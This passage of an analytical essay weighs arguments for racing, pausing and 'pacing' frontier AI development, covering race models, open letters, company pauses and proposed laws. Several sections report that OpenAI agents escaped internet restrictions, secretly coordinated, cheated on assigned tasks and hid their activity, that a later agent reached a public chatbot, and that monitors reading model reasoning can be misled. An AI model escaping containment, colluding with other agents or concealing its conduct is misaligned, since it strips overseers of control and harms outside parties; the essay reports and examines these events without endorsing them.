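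Sutskever left OpenAI and tried a different structure with Safe Superintelligence Inc., which he founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The company would have a single product, a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human. The founders said this would protect them from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety "always remains ahead". Read strictly, this commits them to stopping whenever safety falls behind. But their launch statement includes no measure of safety, no threshold for stopping and no outside judge, so nobody could tell whether they had broken that commitment.

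Amodei made the fullest case for the second premise in November 2026. He argued that the chance of disaster depends on what developers do and is not fixed like a throw of "grim cosmic dice". In his view, whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers add, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built systems may also be among the best defences against badly built ones.

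This argument is persuasive as far as it goes, since some developers plainly take more care than others, but it doesn't show that a careful company will stay careful. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that Anthropic said nothing about incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate. The 10% in the worked example may therefore change.

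### Why a safety company would want to be in front

In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It included having the best AI results each year, going from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and gaining an "overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI made technical leadership a principle in its 2018 Charter, stating that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

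OpenAI (2024) says its founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and that they and Musk agreed later that year to create a for-profit company. To stay in the lead, OpenAI gave up part of the freedom from financial obligations that it had cited in 2015 as a reason to trust it.

The Charter simply asserts that a safety organisation has to lead, but Anthropic gave reasons in 2023. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also need to see how methods and risks change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, it may take large models to prove it. Anthropic added that outsiders who can only send a model questions can't do this work, because it requires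 retraining the model and examining its internal workings.

Altman took a similar view. He called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, though he thought safety should progress faster relative to capabilities than it had.

Anthropic's research argument supports having access to the most capable models. That justifies staying close to the frontier but not advancing it, since a company slightly behind the leader would have models nearly as capable. Governments could also require companies to give outside researchers access to their models, and Amodei himself now wants independent evaluators to have access like an employee's.

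A better reason to be ahead is that other companies may copy the leader's safety practices. Anthropic calls this the race to the top. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, called for one on "safer AI, more ethical AI", according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety*. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

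Amodei's best example is the responsible scaling policy, a commitment to adopt stricter security and deployment measures as a model's measured risks grow. In The Singju Post's transcript *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says that Anthropic was the first to publish one and that the other companies followed within a few months. He benefits from this account, and a rival can publish a similar policy without changing any decisions. Still, if copying the policy makes even a small difference at several large companies, it could matter more than which company wins the race.

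### Whether entering speeds up the race

In its Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

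OpenAI's promise makes sense in the worked example, because if the leader is already careful, a second careful company does little except speed up the race. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough, and it promised nothing about careless rivals, which it would presumably try to beat. A company that thinks well of itself and poorly of its rivals might therefore never have to stop competing.

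Altman cited the clause in 2023 as evidence that OpenAI's structure gave it the right incentives. The clause does not appear in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, and Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman instead expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This covers more parties and more kinds of problem than the Charter did. But it is an expectation with no specified trigger, and it does not commit OpenAI to giving up the lead.

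OpenAI also dropped safety from the 2024 version of its mission statement, according to the year-by-year comparison in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal of "safely" with the company's restructuring into a for-profit. Altman still writes about safety elsewhere, including in the 2026 principles, so it is easy to read too much into the change. But the lost clause matters more than those mentions because it named something OpenAI would have to do.

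Anthropic's record includes a clearer case of restraint. In 2023 the company said it must make "every effort" to avoid safety research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technologies, and it generally did not publish work on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022, but kept it for research and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

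Amodei later said Anthropic had been unsure the model was safe and had not wanted to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told the magazine, adding that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic's decision to delay the release counts for Skinner and against Namier, because an ordinary firm would have released the product. It also shows how little one company can achieve by holding back. Critics argue that the restraint did not last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. It then released models such as Claude 3 Opus, which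 it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what its leaders told people in private. The 2023 essay contains no promise to stay behind, although its account of the delayed release could easily have led readers to expect that Anthropic would.

### What a simple model of a race predicts

Two years before OpenAI was founded, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition affects precautions. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

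A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

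*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

and where this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

When capability has a weight of μ = 1, two teams that hate to lose (*e* = 1) choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. For the two teams, the chance falls to zero if they mind losing only half as much. It also falls to zero if capability matters twice as much (μ = 2), because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

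Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. When the two teams in the first case know their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, and it is the same if they also know each other's. In other cases, which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the conditions. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins a race with many teams.

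The racing argument depends on some developers being more careful than others, but in the model all the teams have the same preferences, and competition alone determines how safe they are. Under these assumptions, an additional team usually increases the danger. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development. Altman and Anthropic would dispute that, since some safety work has made their AI systems more useful.

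The founders' two fears about Google imply different levels of enmity. A team that fears only accidents has no reason to mind a rival's success, so its enmity is zero and it loses nothing by being careful. A team that fears its rival will rule the world has high enmity, which in the model leads every team to cut precautions. So the more a company's case for racing rests on who would rule the world, the less anyone can rely on its caution when the race is close.

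One result does favour the racers, because it shows that a big lead lets the winner be careful. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 has a 20% chance of disaster, while a leader ahead by 0.1 has a 90% chance.

### From companies to nations

As early as July 2017, Musk sent his OpenAI colleagues a news article about the Chinese government's plans for AI and warned, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project.

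Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, turned this concern into a full argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead in superintelligence with the American coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive.

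His second reason to lead is safety, because a lead would make a later pause possible. At some point AI systems may start to do AI research themselves and improve very fast, and whoever is in charge may need to slow down, perhaps for six months, to make sure the systems are under control. A country two years ahead can "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but a country two months ahead has no margin and will keep racing for fear of its rival.

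The argument about a lead agrees with the public-information result of Armstrong and colleagues, but the second premise has changed. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic claimed that they would build AI more carefully than others. Aschenbrenner mainly contrasts democracies with dictatorships, and a democracy can also build AI carelessly. He does warn that the winner must avoid self-destruction. But a lead only gives the country in front the chance to slow down, and his justification for the race, that falling a few months behind could be fatal, makes slowing down harder.

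*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by describing AI as a matter of national survival, Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he predicts more likely. Companies now appeal to the national interest too. In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI called it "critical" for the United States to remain the global leader in AI.

### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They first grant much of what racers believe: that AGI may come soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, and that other countries are racing or soon will. They represent the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and the numbers only rank the outcomes.

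| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides would do better by holding back together. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racers overestimate how good the outcome would be if both sides race. They list five possible catastrophes: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI to seize power, a preventive war by the losing side, a chain of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to AI systems. Solving alignment would remove only the first. Laws, treaties and public debate can help with the others, but racing doesn't leave enough time for them.

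Racing also undermines safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't stop. Both problems bear on Anthropic's central argument for working at the frontier, because access to the best models helps only if researchers have time to use it and the company is willing to act on what they find.

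For these reasons Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. But 1 is still better than 0, so racing remains the better reply to a rival who races. They admit they are unsure what a country should do if it is certain its opponent will race. Their case therefore needs two further claims. The first is that the winner may not gain lasting domination, because a rival slightly behind could steal the model or sabotage the leader. The second is that each side can influence whether the other races, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

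Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), make a related argument about the prize in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They say that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none. They also say that knowledge leaks, so the leader's advances help its rivals. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which the companies could use to train their own.

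The fourth premise is doubtful if a leader's progress also speeds up its followers, because each advance by a careful company then helps careless ones too. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last, such as the one Western firms have held for decades in advanced chip-making machines, which depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. They also accept that AI systems able to improve themselves might give the leader a growing advantage, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to limit it.

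Aschenbrenner had already answered some of this. He agrees that secrets leak and concludes that American companies should lock down their labs, since China could otherwise steal both the methods and the finished models. A lockdown would protect a lead better than doing nothing, but it does not address the o1 case, where rivals learned the most important fact from a public product. Tight secrecy would also work against the race to the top, in which companies publish their safety methods so that others can copy them.

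He is much more pessimistic about cooperation than the critics are, and calls a treaty on AI safety "fanciful". He argues that if a few months' lead is decisive, a country that secretly breaks the agreement gains everything. He would offer China a deal only after it became clear that the United States was going to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about domination weaken his argument against a treaty considerably, because if a small lead isn't decisive, a country gains less by cheating and a treaty is easier to keep. The dispute about treaties is partly about how much a few months' lead matters, and both sides are guessing about that.

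### The race to the top in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the aim of Anthropic's race to the top is to prove that a company can act responsibly and to let competition spread its practices. He rejected the usual reading of the strategy, saying it "does not mean rushing to build safe AI" before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He acknowledged "a real tension". The strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He said that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this, and that it had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

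In 2023 Anthropic had already called the problem a difficult trade-off, so the admission is not entirely new, but the reason for accepting it has changed. The earlier essay justified frontier work mainly by the needs of research, warning that too much caution would leave careful researchers "far behind the frontier". A company in second or third place could meet that need. Amodei now emphasises influence over rivals, which grows with the size of a company's lead, though he notes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

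The two texts also differ on whether continuing AI development or stopping it requires evidence. In 2023 Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe. It said it should always act as if that scenario might be true unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise, and that in a case close to this scenario, the right course might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. In 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

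When Amodei rejects rushing, he is referring to Anthropic's rivalry with other companies. In the same essay he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. To prevent that, some developer in a democracy has to stay ahead of them, and Anthropic is one of the few that could.

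## Letters, essays and bills: safety as a reason to slow down or stop

People who want to pause AI development share the racing companies' fear that someone will build advanced AI carelessly, but they conclude that nobody should build it yet. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to make AI safe.
2. Researchers and governments can use extra time to make AI safer.
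3. Other developers will agree to stop, or governments can make them stop, or the harm they do by carrying on is tolerable.

A simple calculation shows how these depend on one another. Suppose dangerous systems are *D* years away, and making them safe will take *W* years of work at the present rate. Researchers may get less done during a pause, because they have no newer models to study, so each year of pause counts as a fraction *r* of an ordinary year. A pause of *P* years is then long enough if

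*D* + *r* × *P* ≥ *W*.

If *D* is 3 and *W* is 5, a pause must last at least two years when *r* is 1, four years when *r* is one half, and twenty years when *r* is one tenth. A developer whose rivals carry on can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. Nobody has measured *W* or *r*, and people who want a pause have guessed very different values for *W*.

### What campaigners have asked for

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI lab to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter was "asking for too little". In a TIME essay published the same month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide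 moratorium.

The institute launched its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025, and Bloomberg Government covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill, which they summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar).

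| Text | Who should act | What should stop | Until when | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | AI labs, or governments if the labs won't | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Labs are racing to build systems they can't understand or control |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All governments | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Everyone will die, with no second attempt |
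| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Not specified | Development of superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Implied by the two conditions |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government, working with other countries | Nothing yet | No date | AI research by AI may outrun human control |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Congress and a new federal agency | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Permanently for superintelligence; otherwise until a regulator has rules | Companies are losing control of their systems |

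The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause of at least six months, during which labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase that recalls the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The letter included no plan for what to do if the experts failed, though failure was likely if the signatories were right that not even a system's creators could understand or predict it.

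Yudkowsky's estimate of *W* was far higher. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the capabilities of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also thought researchers would have to succeed at the first attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. If he is right, a six-month pause would achieve very little, though he considered it better than nothing.

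The signatories of the 2025 statement want a prohibition with no fixed end date, lasting until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

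The statement's prohibition could be a delay or a permanent ban, depending on whether and when scientists agree on how to build superintelligence safely. That ambiguity probably helped the Future of Life Institute recruit people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute counts about 134,000 signatures on the statement and 32,000 on the 2023 letter.

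Sanders and Casar want both a temporary pause and a permanent ban, which makes the definition of superintelligence important. The institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The bill's summary covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The summary doesn't specify which humans, and if the comparison is with an average adult, models already on sale might qualify, and the permanent ban would apply to products that millions of people use. The sponsors had not released the bill's full text when they announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

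### Who would have to stop, and who would decide

The argument for racing assumes that someone will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does. The 2023 signatories replied that society had already paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, inheritable genetic modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. These examples show that restraint is possible, but the companies and armies of several countries have more to gain from AI than they had from any of these.

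Yudkowsky accepted that a worldwide halt would have to be backed by force. He wanted governments to track every graphics processor sold and to cap the computing power anyone, including armies, could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he thought other governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

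Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this in the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post of extracts from the essay. One wrote that the plan might make sense to someone almost certain of extinction but was "absolutely insane" to anyone who, like the commenter, put the chance below 20%. Others replied that governments already treat nuclear proliferation this way, citing Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to war. A critic pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the examples offer little evidence about bombing a data centre in China. The dispute shows that the third premise is harder to defend if catastrophe is less likely, because the enforcement is harder to justify.

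Several of these texts also contain an objection that safety engineering could not resolve. The 2023 signatories wrote that decisions about replacing human workers or risking control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Under the 2025 statement, even if every scientist thought superintelligence safe, the prohibition would remain until the public also supported developing it. Sanders says in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Mooney and Hunt would call this the sharp key, since it uses a goal everyone endorses to challenge the institutions in charge. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warned that such questions of power fit awkwardly into the language of harm reduction, and here campaigners have had to add them as a separate condition.

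### A letter that asked for the option

The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier asked for much less. They wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let governments "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that it asked for preparation. The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Amodei signed it.

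The letter's signatories write about control, oversight, "emerging risks", "security measures" and an "option to buy time", but never use the word "safety". This wording brought together people who want quite different things. One OpenAI employee who signed was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. A colleague, Micah Carroll, thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgent.

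Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" could be read in two ways. He suspected the public would think of AI models breaking out of test environments, while the signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. He compared the letter's hopeful opening to engineers praising the better commutes a bridge might bring when experts disagreed about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the drafters were right to make it so, because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatures.

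Soon after publication, a count based on LinkedIn's staff figures found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. These shares are small, but the signers include chief scientists and company founders, who know more than outsiders about what is coming. However, the letter did not require the companies to act, since it asked governments to build something that the companies might later have to use. Fortune (2026) reported the long-held worry that a pause would give China an advantage, and said some experts had suggested a verified agreement like those on nuclear arms. The signatories called for international tools but did not specify the terms.

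### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

The letter appeared days after news of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing.

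The damage was slight, but the incident supported the first premise of the pause argument. It was also a problem for the racing argument, because OpenAI's founders had created the organization so that careful people would develop advanced AI first. Amodei noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

At the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement that progress might soon require a slowdown, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a unilateral two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release,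 and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability defined as "critical" in the company's safety rules.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend automated monitoring. Staff are supposed to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Some of that monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that research, some of it by Anthropic, had found this reasoning an unreliable guide to a model's goals.

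Despite the new precautions, a second failure occurred in September, when an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. Work resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

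These pauses count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop. They also support Skinner's view that companies that cite safety sometimes have to give something up for it, though OpenAI had other reasons to pause, since its agents had just attacked another firm and several of its senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Fathom, told Axios in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. The pauses were also short and partial, so the companies gave up less than they would have under the pauses campaigners wanted.

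Anthropic, by contrast, said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in a 186-page report it published days before OpenAI's announcement. Both companies applied much the same test, whether their safeguards were good enough for their models, and each judged for itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's pause and argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. But someone has to decide how much time is enough, and market pressure affects the companies' answers.

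When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, they quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind. They said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour them. This was unfair to OpenAI, which had announced its pause two weeks earlier, though nobody outside the companies could enforce the promises.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

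In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. In terms of the calculation above, he thought *r* was close to zero.

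Amodei thought that by 2026 the models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, and that *r* was therefore high. Two developments had also convinced him that capabilities were advancing faster than safety. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Progress had become drastically faster since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

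Amodei's argument about 2023 is fairly strong if the only use of a pause is to study models. But the Future of Life Institute also wanted time to set up regulators, outside auditors, tracking of computing power, and liability rules. That work did not require models capable of deception, and it would have been useful by the summer of 2026. Amodei now says that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing".

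A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested a better defence of waiting. If campaigners raise the alarm and nothing terrible happens for a few years, people may ignore them the next time. An early pause could have used up public patience before researchers had much to learn from it. But Amodei's approach requires someone to notice in time that slowing down has become worthwhile, and he called for a slowdown only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

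His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
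- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Within a day, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as a dissenter. Agreeing was easy partly because the second and third steps bind nobody until everyone else joins. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't exploit it. Both were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, though Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering.

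In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei was not worried enough to make Anthropic delay. Karpf also objects to the comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. Bankers listen to these supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, but an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. Amodei had asked governments to make the first step compulsory for other frontier companies. This partly answers the objection, but in September the arrangement depended on the company's goodwill.

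### What pacing takes from each side

Amodei's idea of pacing combines parts of both arguments. He accepts the first two premises of the argument for pausing, that capabilities are advancing faster than safety and that more time would help. He also accepts the racing argument's claim that someone will build advanced AI and its conclusion that the United States should stay ahead. He asks companies to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, which avoids the hardest part of the pause argument, getting everyone to stop.

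Martin attributes the preference for pacing to a "collective fatalism" in the industry. On this view, someone will eventually invent the technology, so an indefinite pause is impractical, and the best anyone can do is slow development enough to get safeguards in place first. Pacing also appeals because almost anyone can support it. Axios called "pacing" the "more anodyne term" that all the frontier companies had settled on.

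People already use "pacing" to mean different things. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* uses it for any intentional slowing of AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when developers in a country, or in the world, build AI above a specified level of capability. State legislators who had written frontier AI laws used it for something close to a pause. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once and to keep working together until safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. OpenAI put "pacing" in the title of an announcement about a pause.

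If we apply Chalmers's method of elimination and drop the words "pace" and "pause", Amodei and the campaigners agree that a company should not train a more capable model until its safeguards are adequate. A company that could not meet this condition would have to stop. The two sides still disagree about who judges the safeguards, how long the work will take, and what to do about countries that carry on.

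### The legislative proposals and the question of years

At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Lifland quotes most of them at length:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company.
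4. A company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors until a waiting period has passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
5. The government can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block models provides much of the force that Karpf found missing in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to replace tough state laws with a weak federal one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

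Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project support the first three principles and like the waiting period, but they estimate that it would achieve little by itself. In their model, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For these figures, they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If a company kept to a 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a pretraining run, the first large stage of training, by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued, though they think this figure is slightly too low.

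These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, as Lifland says, but they suggest that stopping a training run, the most visible kind of pause, may gain very little time when AI systems are doing much of the research. The 2023 letter called for a stop to large training runs and expressly exempted AI development in general.

On the fifth principle, Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The science of risk assessment is immature, so officials will face disputed judgments about whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities. A limit on computing power would be easier for them to check, but it would slow a careful company as much as a careless one. Lifland still agrees that the government should have the power to block models, which he thinks is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

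The larger disagreement is about *W*, which Lifland puts at many years, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, but he puts less weight on it because he thinks careful developers can make the risk "very small" and today's models are good enough to learn from.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to the concern about China by saying that the United States has other ways to slow it down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to that end, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. Mowshowitz accepts this part of the case but thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make advanced AI safe. Good safeguards solve most problems with present systems, Mowshowitz says, but that doesn't show they will work on much more capable ones.

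Amodei and Lifland may differ more in tone than in substance, since neither puts a number on "very small". Amodei claimed in September that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk. If that meant cutting it from 30% to 10%, Lifland could agree and still find 10% intolerable. But the policies differ sharply when safety work needs more time than the lead provides. If dangerous systems are three years away, the safety work takes five years and a pause doesn't slow that work, a country two years ahead could pause alone and finish in time. If the work takes fifteen years, the country would need a twelve-year lead. With a shorter lead, it must either persuade its rivals to stop or build the system before it knows how to control it.

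## Release decisions: safety as a reason to close or open model weights

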